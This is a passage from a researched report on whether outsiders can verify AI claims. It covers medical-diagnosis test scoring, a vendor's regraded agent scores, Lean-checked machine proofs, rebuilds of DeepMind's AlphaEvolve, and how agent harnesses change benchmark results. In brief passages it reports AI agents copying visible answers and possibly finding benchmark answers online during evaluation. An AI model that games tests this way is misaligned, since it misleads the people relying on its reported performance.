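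Outsiders could check the scores without those instructions if Microsoft released a transcript of every case. Physicians could then mark the diagnoses themselves and look for cases where the model with access to the file had revealed too much. For the 2025 paper, Microsoft's own physicians reviewed 508 of that model's responses, flagged eight as potentially problematic and concluded that none had revealed the diagnosis. They also marked 56 of the system's diagnoses and mostly agreed with the automatic marks.

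A doctor treating a real patient has no published answer to compare with the system's diagnosis, so the doctor has to rely on the system's record with similar patients. SDBench is a poor guide to that record because it consists of unusually hard cases. Nori and colleagues point out that none of the patients in the 2025 test were healthy, so the test could not measure how often MAI-DxO finds a disease that isn't there.

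### A vendor that lists what it withholds

Leni, a company that sells an AI business analyst of the same name, is more explicit about what outsiders can and cannot check. *Where Does Agent Reliability Come From?*, by its founder, Dastidar (2026), describes a system in which small specialist models check a larger model's work for mistakes. When the larger model edits a spreadsheet, ordinary office software recalculates the formulas. A specialist model then compares the new values with the user's request and sends any apparent errors back for correction.

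Dastidar states that the company has not released the specialist models' weights, the data used to train them or the prompts used in the product. The paper also omits the sampling settings and the exact version of the harness. The company has published its results for each task, including runs that went badly, along with the scripts it used to audit them. The paper names the open models the company used to build the specialists and explains how the company trained them.

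These records helped Leni correct one of its own scores. It had reported 77.6% on GAIA, a test of research tasks that require several tools. When Dastidar's team regraded 803 stored runs, it found that the figure combined the best of three attempts on the easiest tasks with single attempts on others. Counting one attempt per task lowered the score to 75.2%. Anyone can repeat the regrading from the published answers, without the specialist models or the prompts.

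The team also searched the records for signs that the agent had found GAIA's answers online. In seven of the correct runs, the agent had come across web addresses associated with the test, usually in search results. If it had used the answers in all seven, the score would fall to 70.9%. Outsiders can examine those runs and judge for themselves whether it did.

Outsiders have much less evidence about why the system works. On SpreadsheetBench, a test of spreadsheet tasks, Leni scored 91.25%, and the larger model alone scored 80.25%. Dastidar attributes 9.5 of the 11 points to the withheld prompts and the rest of the harness. The checking step contributed the other 1.5 points by correcting the answers to six of the 400 tasks.

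Dastidar's most important claim is that a separate model makes a better checker than the model that did the work. When the company gave the checking job to the larger model, the number of rescued tasks fell from six to two. This evidence is weak because it rests on a difference of four tasks in a single internal experiment. Two full runs of the same system disagreed on 11 tasks, although server failures probably caused most of those differences. Repeating the experiment many times would provide stronger evidence, but outsiders cannot do so without the specialist's weights.

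Dastidar calls the withheld parts the main obstacle to "independent verification of the mechanism as opposed to the scores". Another team could follow the published training method and build its own checker from public data. Success would support the general idea, but failure might only mean the team lacked Leni's training data, which came from three years of its customers' work.

### Proofs that a machine can check

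Mathematics offers the best reason to think that withheld components sometimes don't matter. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by a model it had not released, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. *New Math from OpenAI* (Mowshowitz, October 2026) reports that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt. According to the Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (November 2026), about 45% of the manuscripts came with computer-checkable proof code, which would be around 325.

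Lean is a programming language for writing mathematics. An author states a theorem in Lean and writes out the proof, and a small program called the kernel checks that every step follows from the rules of logic. The author can type the word "sorry" in place of a missing step, so a finished proof must contain none. When OpenAI released an earlier set of ten proofs in August 2026, Quartz (2026) noted that they contained no "sorry" placeholders.

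noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* explains that the proof code lets a reader trust Lean's kernel instead of the model. The theorem would still be true even if OpenAI never released the model's weights, prompts or harness. The same reasoning applies to other results that are easier to check than to find, such as the mathematical constructions produced by Google DeepMind's closed agent AlphaEvolve.

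Failed attempts don't cast doubt on a proof. OpenAI's model made no reported progress on about 3,600 problems, but the proofs it did find are no less reliable for that. A significant result from Kosmos, however, would be less convincing if many other analyses had been unsuccessful. Edison's notebooks and OpenAI's Lean files both let readers check an output, but only the Lean files settle whether the claim is true.

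Lean confirms that a proof establishes the statement in the code, but that statement may not match the problem the mathematician had in mind. In an extreme case, a theorem about "every whole number that is both even and odd" would pass the check whatever it claimed about such numbers, because none exist. noze identifies comparing the formal statement with the original problem as the step that remains for a human. This comparison requires expertise, but it usually takes much less work than checking a long proof by hand.

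More than half of the October papers had no such code, so mathematicians have to check them in the usual way. *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts on unsolved math problems* (Retraction Watch, 2026) quoted one person who expected more errors to come to light. OpenAI had withdrawn the three papers because of a sign error, which Lean would reject in the steps of a formal proof. We can't use the three withdrawals to estimate how many of the 722 papers contain mistakes, because nobody could have read them all in one day.

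A checked proof also doesn't record how the model found it. The finished argument may look nothing like the search that led to it, and readers cannot tell whether the model worked alone, used other software or received hints. For the ten results in August, the proofs alone would not have shown how the work was divided. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* explains that people prepared the manuscripts with the model's help, and that the model then wrote the Lean code.

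The same is true of cost and the failure rate. OpenAI estimated that the tokens needed to find the ten solutions would cost about $2,000 in total. Willison (2026) noted that the company had not said how many other problems it had tried without success. If it had tried a thousand, the cost per solution, including failed attempts, would be far higher than the announcement suggested.

The October release is more informative in this respect because it gives a total of about 4,000 problems. The model made progress on 372 of them, or about 9%, and must have fully solved fewer, because some of the papers report only partial progress. The 9% figure is only a rough guide to how the model would do on other problems, since it depends on how OpenAI chose the 4,000. A mathematician who wants to use one of the theorems can ignore all of this, but someone deciding whether to pay for the model to work on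 a new problem would need to know how OpenAI chose the problems, what each attempt cost and what kinds of problem the model failed to solve.

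## Rebuilding a closed agent from its published description

When Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve in May 2025, it published the mathematical constructions the agent had found, so anyone could check them, but not the agent's code. Several teams have since built their own versions from the paper, and some match or slightly beat AlphaEvolve's reported scores. Nobody outside Google can tell how closely these versions resemble the original. Later experiments suggest that the teams misdirected much of their effort toward how the agent searches for a solution, because how people set up the problem often mattered more.

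### How AlphaEvolve works

AlphaEvolve improves computer programs by trial and error. In *AlphaEvolve*, Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025) applied it to more than 50 mathematical problems. It matched the best known result on about 75% of them and improved on it in about 20%. One problem is to fit 26 circles of any size into a square with sides of length 1, without overlaps, so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. AlphaEvolve reached a sum of 2.63586, compared with the previous best of 2.634.

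The user supplies a starting program, marks the parts that AlphaEvolve may change, and writes a scoring function. For the circle-packing problem, the program outputs the centres and radii of 26 circles, and the scoring function checks for overlaps and adds up the radii. AlphaEvolve then runs a loop, which the paper gives in six lines of simplified code.

The loop depends on a store of earlier programs and their scores. The paper's section on evolution describes the store's algorithm in one sentence, as "inspired by a combination" of two older methods, MAP-Elites and island models. MAP-Elites sorts programs into cells by features such as length or running time and keeps the best program in each cell. An island model maintains several separate populations and occasionally copies good programs from one to another. The sentence doesn't specify which features define the cells, how many islands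 there are or when programs move between them.

At the start of each round, AlphaEvolve draws one parent program from the store, along with several others as inspiration. Novikov and colleagues say the aim is to refine the best programs without neglecting unusual ones, but they don't give the probability of choosing each program or the number used as inspiration.

AlphaEvolve then builds a prompt. The paper lists its contents as the parent program, the earlier programs with their scores, instructions for proposing changes, and any background the user provides, such as equations or research papers. It also includes an example prompt, but with long passages cut. A model can write some of the instructions, and AlphaEvolve evolves these in a second store, which the paper describes only as analogous to the first.

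Next, a language model proposes edits by copying a passage of the program and writing its replacement. The paper gives the exact format for these edits. It also names the two models used, Gemini 2.0 Flash for speed and Gemini 2.0 Pro for quality, but doesn't give the share of requests each receives.

Scoring is the best-specified step because the user writes the scoring function. The user can also set tests of increasing difficulty, so programs that do badly on the easy ones never reach the harder ones, which need more compute.

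The final step returns new programs to the store, but the published accounts differ on which ones. The six lines of code return every new program, while the caption beside them mentions only "promising solutions". *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), which describes a later use of the agent, reports that only top-ranked correct programs return. The choice could matter because keeping weak programs may preserve an odd idea that proves useful later, while a stricter rule fills the store with what already works.

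Novikov and colleagues tested which parts of AlphaEvolve contribute to its results. On matrix multiplication, performance fell when they removed any one of four features, including the background in the prompt and the stronger model. It also fell when they gave the model the same starting program every time instead of drawing on the store, which is good evidence that the store helps on that task. But they did not compare different designs for the store, so a rebuilder cannot tell from these tests whether the missing details matter.

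The AlphaEvolve paper also says little about the work people did outside the automated loop. In *Some comments on AlphaEvolve*, Davis (2025) asked DeepMind to publish the problems on which AlphaEvolve had found no improvement, and to report how much human time, computing and experimentation with settings each result had taken. Davis pointed out that AlphaEvolve has many optional settings, and that readers could not tell how well it performs when these are not carefully adjusted.

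### What the cloud service reveals

At the launch, DeepMind's Pushmeet Kohli said AlphaEvolve needed too much computing power to offer freely on the company's servers (Gibney, 2025, *New Google AI Chatbot Tackles Complex Math and Science*). *AlphaEvolve on Google Cloud* (Vuskovic and Nawalgaria, 2025) announced in December 2025 that Google was releasing the agent through its cloud business. Customers run the scoring function themselves. According to Google Cloud's *Logical flow and architecture of the Cloud AlphaEvolve agent*, Google runs the models, the program store, the prompt builder and the code that connects them, so the components that the paper describes least stay on Google's side.

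Google Cloud's *AlphaEvolve API reference* fills in some of the gaps. When a program has several scores, such as speed and accuracy, the customer can set how often AlphaEvolve picks parents from the Pareto frontier. The frontier consists of the programs that no rival beats on one score without doing worse on another. Otherwise, the service uses "standard fitness-based selection", which could mean many different rules. By default, the prompt shows the model only the part of the program it may change. According to the reference, each program joins the selection pool once it has a score, which supports the six-line code over the stricter accounts. The reference does not include the prompt template or the store's algorithm, and Google Cloud's *Overview of AlphaEvolve* describes the search only as "a state-of-the-art evolutionary heuristic".

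The same reference discloses a safety filter that a rebuilder would have had no reason to include. The filter can discard a prompt without notifying the customer, whose software may then wait indefinitely for a program. Google advises customers to remove security-sensitive phrases from their problem descriptions and error messages. Two customers with the same problem could therefore get different results if they word it differently.

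Customers can retrieve the source code and scores of every program the service generates. With enough of these records, an outsider could study how the search behaves without seeing its code. But the records would come from the current service, which differs from the system in the 2025 paper. The service no longer offers either of the original Gemini 2.0 models, and its default model changed three times between June and October 2026, though customers can fix the model for new experiments.

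### Four rebuilds

OpenEvolve, the first public rebuild, appeared within weeks of the announcement, but other teams have had difficulty getting good results from it on the circle problem. In *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026) ran it for 300 rounds with two OpenAI models and reached a total of 2.541, well below the record that AlphaEvolve had broken. OpenEvolve's runs failed on three of the nine problems they tried. In *CodeEvolve*, Assumpção, Ferreira and colleagues (2025) got a best total of 2.6245 from three OpenEvolve runs with a small open model. Neither team could tell how much of the shortfall came from a detail missing from DeepMind's paper and how much from the models, the settings or faults in OpenEvolve.

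ShinkaEvolve, from the Japanese company Sakana AI, did much better, reaching 2.63598, which is 0.00012 more than AlphaEvolve's total. Sakana's *ShinkaEvolve* reports that this took only 150 attempts and credits three mechanisms. One balances refining good programs against trying new ideas when the system picks a parent. Another rejects programs that are too similar to earlier ones before spending time scoring them. The third learns which language model works best on the task and uses it more often. Sakana presents these as its own innovations, so ShinkaEvolve is better described as a competitor to AlphaEvolve than as a copy.

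CodeEvolve is closer to DeepMind's description, with islands, MAP-Elites cells, evolving prompts and edits in the same format. In the latest version of their paper, Assumpção and colleagues report that it matches or beats AlphaEvolve on five of nine problems. These include packing 26 circles, where it also reached 2.63598, and 32 circles, where it reached 2.93956 against AlphaEvolve's 2.93794. With an open model, it passed AlphaEvolve's total for 26 circles after about 900 model calls costing roughly $6. It fell well short on two problems in mathematical analysis, scoring 0.881 against 0.961 on the one with the larger gap. Because AlphaEvolve is closed, they could only compare their results with DeepMind's published scores, and they warn that differences in computing budget or implementation could affect the comparison.

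In *GigaEvo*, Khrulkov, Galichin and colleagues (2025) tested whether others could reproduce AlphaEvolve's results. They write that DeepMind's account leaves "many design and implementation choices unspecified". Their system also reached 2.63598 for 26 circles. The second problem was to place 11 points in a triangle so that the smallest triangle formed by any three of them is as large as possible. GigaEvo scored 0.0364 against AlphaEvolve's 0.0365, with the points in almost the same positions. Khrulkov and colleagues concluded that their system "captures the essential algorithmic principles underlying AlphaEvolve's success".

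### Why a matching score is weak evidence

That conclusion doesn't follow, because very different systems can reach the same score. Gideoni and colleagues showed this with two deliberately simple methods. In independent sampling, they gave a model the same prompt 2,000 times and kept the best program. In sequential sampling, they asked for 20 programs, picked three at random from those that ran successfully, and showed them to the model with their scores before asking for 20 more. They did this for ten rounds, and repeated the whole process from scratch for a total of six runs. The central idea of an evolutionary search is to favour high-scoring programs when choosing what to show the model, and neither method does this.

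| System | How it chooses and changes programs | Model | Best total for 26 circles |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEvolve | Cells and islands, with details unpublished | Gemini 2.0 Flash and Pro | 2.63586 |
| ShinkaEvolve | Balanced choice of parents, rejection of near-copies | Gemini 2.5 models | 2.63598 |
| CodeEvolve | Cells and islands, with evolving prompts | Qwen3-Coder-30B | 2.63598 |
| GigaEvo | Cells on a single island, with whole programs rewritten | Qwen3-235B | 2.63598 |
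| Sequential sampling | Three random working programs as examples | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.63590 |
| Independent sampling | No store | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.632 |

Three of the systems reach the same total to five decimal places, probably because 2.63598 is at or very near the highest possible total, so any good enough search will end there. Similar positions for the circles or points are no better as evidence of a shared method, because unrelated methods that both find the best arrangement will produce the same positions. If sequential sampling can beat AlphaEvolve's total without selecting by score, then beating that total can't show that a rebuilder has recovered AlphaEvolve's selection rule.

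Teams rebuilding AlphaEvolve also reached different conclusions about which parts matter. Khrulkov and colleagues used a single island because they saw no apparent benefit from multiple islands in early tests. They also had the model rewrite whole programs, because many open models struggled with DeepMind's edit format. Assumpção and colleagues found that the pattern of movement between islands was a key factor in beating AlphaEvolve's score for packing 32 circles. Both teams could be right about their own systems, since one component's effect may depend on the others, but neither result shows whether the islands help AlphaEvolve.

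Changing the model and prompt can reverse the ranking of two rebuilds. When Gideoni and colleagues ran ShinkaEvolve and OpenEvolve with different models, ShinkaEvolve easily beat OpenEvolve at packing 26 circles. When Assumpção and colleagues ran both with the same small open model, OpenEvolve did slightly better, with a best sum of radii of 2.6245 against ShinkaEvolve's 2.6155.

A harder problem would be a better test of a rebuild. In one of its best-known results, AlphaEvolve raised the record for how many equal spheres can touch a central sphere in 11 dimensions from 592 to 593. With a budget of $20, both simple methods reached 438, ShinkaEvolve reached 402, and OpenEvolve reached 348 in its 300 rounds. AlphaEvolve clearly had some advantage, which could have been a better search, a much larger budget, or advice from mathematicians. Outsiders can't separate these explanations using the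 published account.

### The search space and the prompt

Gideoni and colleagues then asked what affects the results if the design of the search often doesn't. They gave ShinkaEvolve and the two simple methods the same prompts and $20 each on nine of AlphaEvolve's problems. Sequential sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on six problems, and independent sampling did so on four. Sequential sampling also matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published scores on four. The comparison is limited because the team could afford only one ShinkaEvolve run per problem and had to adjust ShinkaEvolve's settings to make it competitive. But both simple methods also beat ShinkaEvolve on eight of ten difficult optimisation tasks, and sequential sampling beat a specialised agent on six of ten machine learning competitions.

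The largest improvement came from changing the search space, the set of solutions a program can express. One of AlphaEvolve's problems is to find a function that minimizes a certain quantity. DeepMind used an existing formulation that builds the function from four terms, and AlphaEvolve lowered the record from 0.3523 to 0.3521. ShinkaEvolve and both simple methods also reached 0.3521. Gideoni and colleagues then changed the formulation themselves, allowing eight terms and rescaling them to avoid numerical errors. With this change, all three methods reached 0.3482, an improvement roughly 20 times as large as AlphaEvolve's.

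Restricting the search space had the opposite effect. When the team capped each circle's radius at 0.1, ShinkaEvolve and the simple methods all stopped at 2.514. Someone who rebuilt AlphaEvolve's search perfectly but formulated the problem badly would get a poor score and might wrongly blame the search.

The prompt can also contain part of the solution. ShinkaEvolve's standard prompt for the circles gives the best known total and suggests larger circles in the middle, smaller ones at the edges and particular software for calculating the radii. ShinkaEvolve reached 2.63598 in all three runs with this prompt and in one of three with a prompt that only stated the problem. Six runs are too few to establish whether the hints helped, because even if they made no difference, four successes scattered at random among the six runs would include all three runs with the standard prompt one time in five.

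An earlier workshop version of the same study provides a clearer example. Independent sampling matched ShinkaEvolve's total with 1,000 programs after the researchers added a function that calculates the best radii for any given set of centres. The function helps because this part of the problem has an exact solution. If dᵢⱼ is the distance between two centres and wᵢ is the distance from a centre to the nearest side of the square, the best radii

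maximise Σ rᵢ, subject to rᵢ + rⱼ ≤ dᵢⱼ and 0 ≤ rᵢ ≤ wᵢ

Standard software can solve this quickly, so the model's programs have to find only 52 numbers (two coordinates for each centre) instead of 78. A paper that described the search in full but left out this function would omit much of the reason the search succeeded.

Prompt hints don't always transfer between systems. When Gideoni and colleagues gave ShinkaEvolve's prompt to their two simple methods, both did worse than with no hints. The researchers suspect that ShinkaEvolve's developers wrote the prompt to correct that system's typical mistakes. A rebuilder may therefore need both the original prompt and the original search.

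Other evidence suggests that human advice was important to AlphaEvolve as well. Novikov and colleagues acknowledge that the mathematicians Javier Gómez-Serrano and Terence Tao suggested most of the problems on which it made discoveries and advised on how to formulate them. Both later worked on *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025), which used AlphaEvolve on 67 problems. According to Gideoni and colleagues, that paper noted that a good formulation, or a mention of a relevant theorem, could decide whether the agent improved a result or got stuck. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) found that expert users spent many months working out which constraints and scoring rules would guide AlphaEvolve to valid solutions.

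Assumpção and colleagues give more credit to the search. Of the versions of CodeEvolve they compared, only the full one beat AlphaEvolve on the 32-circle problem, and a simpler version needed more than twice as many attempts to match it on the 26-circle problem. They used a small open model, whereas Gideoni and colleagues gave their simple methods Gemini 2.5 Pro. A weaker model may need more help from the search, which would reconcile the findings, but nobody has shown this. DeepMind also found in its own tests that the store helped on the sphere problem, where the simple methods did badly, so the search design probably matters more on some problems than others.

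The May 2025 paper gave outsiders little help in judging which of its omissions mattered. The program store was an obvious gap, so rebuilders designed their own islands, cells and selection rules. In February 2026, a controlled comparison showed that these choices mattered less than the formulation and the prompt on many of the problems. If DeepMind had reported the budget, the number of attempts and the human advice behind each result, as Davis requested, outsiders would have had reason to test those explanations much sooner. Gideoni and colleagues now recommend that anyone announcing a discovery disclose the search setup and the expert knowledge used to make it.

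### Rebuilding from text alone

We can't tell from the AlphaEvolve rebuilds how often a written description is good enough to rebuild from, because nobody can compare them with the original code. Kohler and colleagues could make that comparison in their study of 48 social-science papers, all of which human checkers had already confirmed to be fully reproducible.

The researchers had a language model extract each paper's methods and blank out every number in its results tables. An agent received the methods, the empty tables and the original data, and wrote a new program to fill in each table. The researchers barred it from the paper and the original code, and searched its activity for signs that it had found either. In early versions of the experiment, agents that could see the results had often copied them. The final comparison covered 222 tables with more than 14,000 entries.

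For the three best agents, over 85% of the estimated effects had the same sign as the original, and over 70% fell within the original 95% confidence interval. These tests are lenient, because the agents had the original data, so a perfect rebuild would have produced the same numbers, and guessing would get the sign right about half the time. Still, the agents worked only from descriptions of the methods, and the original code averaged more than 5,000 lines.

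The researchers then had another agent compare the old and new code wherever the results differed. It traced most errors to the papers, which had left out a step or contradicted their own code. Fewer came from agents that misunderstood or ignored the instructions. The exact split is uncertain because the researchers relied on language models to identify the causes. But even papers that had passed a reproducibility check often failed to describe what their authors had done.

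The results probably overstate how well this would work for an agent system. Economists and political scientists use many standard methods, so an agent that reads "we control for age and income" can often guess the rest of the method. No comparable standard exists for how a program store should choose a parent or when a memory should expire. The social scientists had also released their data, and their calculations didn't depend on a commercial language model that might later become unavailable.

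The biggest difference is that people can learn more from a failure when they have the original code. Kohler and colleagues had it, so they could trace a wrong number to a missing sentence. When OpenEvolve reached only 2.541, people outside Google had no original code to compare it with, so they couldn't tell from the result which sentence was missing from DeepMind's paper.

AlphaEvolve is also easier to rebuild than most agents, because a short program can score each attempt immediately. A team rebuilding Kosmos would need experts to judge its reports every time the team tried a different world model design.

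## How an undisclosed harness changes the meaning of a benchmark score

Leaderboards usually list an agent's benchmark score beside the name of its language model, so readers treat the score as a measure of the model, although the harness helped to produce it. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, argue that the harness often matters more than the model when the models have similar abilities and the tasks take many steps. Their experiment supports this, but studies with a wider range of models have found the opposite. The results differ largely because the researchers chose different models and harnesses, so readers cannot credit a fixed share of a score to the model.

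### Splitting the variation in scores

Researchers who run several models in several harnesses get a benchmark score for each pair, and can then ask why the scores differ. Some models may score higher than others on average across the harnesses, and some harnesses may lead to higher average scores across the models. A harness may also help some models more than others, which statisticians call an interaction.

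Variance, the average squared distance from the mean, measures how much the scores differ. If every model runs in every harness, the variance of the whole grid splits exactly into three parts:

Var(B) = model part + harness part + interaction

The model part is the variance of the models' averages, and the harness part is the variance of the harnesses' averages. To find the interaction, we predict each score by adding its model's average to its harness's average and subtracting the overall average. The interaction is the average squared error of these predictions.

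### Three models in three harnesses

Zhang and colleagues ran GPT-5.4, Kimi K2.6 and GLM-5.1 on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, using three harnesses they designed. The minimal harness gives the model its whole history at every step and does not retry failed tools or check the work. The improved harness summarises older steps, offers fewer tools and retries failed tools. The full harness also checks the work at each step, detects repeated loops and can return to an earlier state. Each score in the table is the percentage of tasks solved, averaged over two runs.

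| Model | Minimal | Improved | Full | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5 | 56.5 | 65.5 | 58.17 |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0 | 58.5 | 63.5 | 59.00 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0 | 59.0 | 60.5 | 57.17 |
| Average | 53.17 | 58.00 | 63.17 | 58.11 |

The models' averages are 0.06, 0.89 and 0.94 points from the overall average of 58.11. The harnesses' averages are 4.94, 0.11 and 5.06 points from it. In squared percentage points, this gives

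model part = (0.06² + 0.89² + 0.94²) / 3 ≈ 0.56

harness part = (4.94² + 0.11² + 5.06²) / 3 ≈ 16.67

The interaction is the variation that the model and harness averages don't predict. For GLM-5.1 in the full harness, the averages predict a score of 58.17 + 63.17 − 58.11, or about 63.2. Its actual score was 65.5, so the full harness suited this model better than the averages suggest. The mean squared error across all nine scores is 1.81, which is the interaction's part of the total variance of 19.04. The harness accounts for about 88% of that total, and the model for about 3%.

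The paper's headline ratio of 7.8 comes from a slightly different calculation. Zhang and colleagues calculated the variance of each model's three scores, getting 29.56, 12.17 and 13.72, an average of 18.48. The variances of the three scores in each harness were 1.72, 1.17 and 4.22, an average of 2.37. Dividing 18.48 by 2.37 gives 7.8.

Both averages include the interaction of 1.81: 18.48 is 16.67 + 1.81, and 2.37 is 0.56 + 1.81. Wang, Zhao and Ding (2026), in *MedicalHarness*, prove that this always happens in a complete grid. Adding the same amount to both numbers moves their ratio closer to 1, in this case from about 30 to about 8. This is hard to see in the paper because it uses the same symbols for the separate parts in its formula and for the averages in its results.

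### Why the ratio is so high

The harness effect looks solid, since every model scored 8.5 to 13 points higher in the full harness than in the minimal one. In the run logs, agents in the minimal harness often found a plausible fix but then ran out of steps or lost track of what they had done. The full harness caught more failed edits and incomplete fixes before agents submitted their work. These differences may explain the gap in scores.

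The differences between models are much less certain. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, reran unchanged agents on 445 SWE-bench Verified tasks and found that 6% to 8% of the outcomes changed with one model. At 7%, two runs of 100 tasks would typically differ by two or three points. Noise of that size would add about 0.4 on average to the model part, which is only 0.56 in total. Zhang and colleagues' repeat runs agreed surprisingly closely, never differing by more than one point.

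Zhang and colleagues also report that, across three models and three harnesses, switching harnesses reversed the order of a pair of models in six of nine possible comparisons. Six is the maximum for a grid of this size, but three equally good models would produce six reversals by chance nearly half the time.

The ratio of 7.8 depends heavily on which models and harnesses were in the grid. The team chose three models with almost the same score on a coding leaderboard (45.4, 45.3 and 44.6) and designed the harnesses to differ. Without the minimal harness, the ratio would fall to about 3.3. If the grid had instead included a fourth model that scored 20 points below the average in every harness, the ratio would fall to about 0.2.

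Zhang and colleagues limit their claim to models of comparable ability and say that the ratio of 7.8 is not universal. But they have no independent way to decide which models are comparable, and they acknowledge that harnesses affect the leaderboard they used. If another team found large differences between models, defenders of the claim could reply that those models were not comparable.

The choice of tasks is another weakness. The claim is about long tasks, but the benchmark labels 91 of the 100 as taking a programmer an hour or less. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) also warned that the benchmark was increasingly contaminated, meaning that models may have seen its answers in training. If all three models had seen many of the answers, their scores could be closer together than their abilities are.

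### A larger experiment on medical tasks

Wang and colleagues ran five open models in five harnesses, including Claude Code and Codex, on 107 medical tasks. The agents had to calculate clinical scores, find facts in long patient histories, process clinical data, and use a web browser for jobs such as contesting a denied insurance claim. Every combination of model and harness attempted each task three times, for a total of 8,025 attempts. Averaged over the four kinds of task, the model accounted for 58% of the variance, the harness for 12%, their interaction for 12%, and differences between repeated runs for 18%.

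The harness mattered most for finding facts in long histories, where it accounted for 25% of the variance, or 40% including its interaction with the model. It mattered much less for clinical calculations, where it accounted for 5%. Changing the model had a larger effect than changing the harness on every kind of task in this experiment. The ratio of the harness's effect to the model's was between 0.18 and 0.64, compared with 7.8 in the coding experiment.

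The models in this experiment differed from one another much more than those Zhang and colleagues tested. In the harness OpenClaw, for example, Qwen3.6 completed 46% of the browser tasks and GPT-OSS-120B completed 3%. All five harnesses were also released products, whereas Zhang and colleagues had deliberately included a bare one. Even so, the result depended on which models Wang and colleagues included. When they used only the three models in their main comparison, the ratio for finding facts in long histories rose from 0.64 to 1.45, which reverses the conclusion for those tasks.

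*Harness-Bench* (Yao, Tan and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models in seven harnesses on 274 practical work tasks. When the variance in the published scores is split, the model accounts for 51% and the harness for 11%. Without the two weakest models, Gemma-4-31B and Qwen3.8-27B, the shares become 31% and 28%. Each combination was run only once, so the interaction between model and harness can't be separated from noise.

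| Experiment | Model | Harness | Interaction | Repeated runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues: three similar models, three contrasting harnesses | 3% | 87% | 9% | 1% |
| Wang and colleagues: five varied models, five released harnesses | 58% | 12% | 12% | 18% |
| Yao and colleagues: ten models, seven released harnesses | 51% | 11% | 38% (includes noise) | Not measured |
| Yao and colleagues, without the two weakest models | 31% | 28% | 41% (includes noise) | Not measured |

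Wang and colleagues also found that, on clinical calculations and patient histories, harnesses changed scores mainly by affecting whether the agent gave an answer at all. In eight of ten combinations of model and task type, scores on the questions that every harness had answered differed by only 2 to 6 points between harnesses. The share of questions answered differed by as much as 54 points. With Qwen3.6, the harness ZeroClaw ran out of time in 50 of 96 attempts at clinical calculations. Someone who saw only the low score might blame the model's medical knowledge when the harness had been too slow.

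### Comparisons between real products

Some of the clearest examples come from SWE-bench Pro, a harder programming benchmark. When Deng and Da (2025) introduced it in *SWE-Bench Pro*, they ran all the models in one harness, and each solved fewer than 45% of the tasks. Zhang and colleagues cite a leaderboard from March 2026 on which six leading models scored between 41.0% and 45.9% in the benchmark's standard harness. Claude Opus 4.5 had the top score, but it reached 55.4% in Claude Code. Changing the harness raised its score by 9.5 points, about twice the 4.9-point gap between the highest and lowest of the six models.

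The gaps can be even larger between a specialised harness and a general one. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor and Stroebl, 2025) tested nine models on nine benchmarks. According to Zhang and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68% on a small version of SWE-bench Verified in SWE-agent, a harness built for programming, and 34% in the leaderboard's general-purpose harness. GPT-5 scored 46% in SWE-agent and 12% in the general harness. Newer models than these 2025 ones may score higher in a general harness. *DeltaScience* (2026) found that moving the model HY4 from one harness to another raised its score on scientific problems by 11 points, while changing the model within a harness changed the score by 5 or 6 points.

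A large ratio between a model's scores in two harnesses can come from very few tasks. Gertler and colleagues cite a mobile programming benchmark on which Claude Opus 4.5 scored 2% in the harness OpenCode and 12% in Cursor, and they call this a sixfold difference. The benchmark had 50 tasks, so the model solved one in OpenCode and six in Cursor.

A harness can also matter much more when the model can read only a little text at a time. Lewis (2026), in *Same Model, Different Harness*, limited a model to about 20,000 tokens at a time. A harness that shortened old tool results and responded when the agent got stuck raised the number of tasks solved from 43 to 72 out of 169. In Wang and colleagues' main experiment, the models could read far more text at once, and the harnesses summarised old material in only 2% to 5% of attempts, so a better way of summarising could not have changed many of the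 results.

Liu and Han's study is the strongest evidence that established harnesses often perform alike. They ran seven models in Claude Code, OpenCode and the very simple mini-SWE-agent, and used repeat runs to measure noise. On 45 hard tasks, changing the harness altered 13% of outcomes, the same as rerunning the same agent, while changing the model altered 26%. On the set of 445 tasks, they could rule out a difference of more than 5 points in eight of twelve comparisons between harnesses.

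The exceptions depended on the model. With Qwen3.8-27B, OpenCode scored 8 to 9 points below the other harnesses on the larger set. A likely reason is that OpenCode did not ask the model to continue when a response reached the length limit. But with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, OpenCode led mini-SWE-agent by 14 points on the hard tasks. Liu and Han also calculated that a test of 45 tasks would miss a 13-point difference about half the time. Many small comparisons of harnesses are therefore inconclusive.

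When the range of models is wide enough, the model matters more than the harness. Shi, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index*, tested eight models, each with two harnesses, on 54 benchmarks. The gap between the best and worst models was 5.2 times the gap between the best and worst harnesses. The models ranged from Claude Opus 4.6 to the small, cheap GPT-5-nano, so a large gap between models is unsurprising.

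### Locked-harness and factorial testing

In locked-harness testing, researchers run every model in the same harness, as Deng and Da did. This gives a fair ranking of the models in that harness, but the ranking might be different in another. In Zhang and colleagues' grid, GPT-5.4 comes first in the minimal harness, Kimi K2.6 in the improved one and GLM-5.1 in the full one. Noise could explain these small gaps, but a leaderboard based on only one of the harnesses would still show a single model in first place.

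A locked harness also has to stay the same and work properly with the benchmark. Epoch AI reports in *SWE-bench Verified* that it significantly upgraded its harness in February 2026, so older scores may not be comparable with newer ones. Liu and Han cite a harness that scored 19.1% with a minimal connection to a benchmark and 73.4% with a complete one. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) reports in *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* that it guarded against this kind of error by first reproducing the scores OpenAI had reported for GPT-5.4 in Codex CLI.

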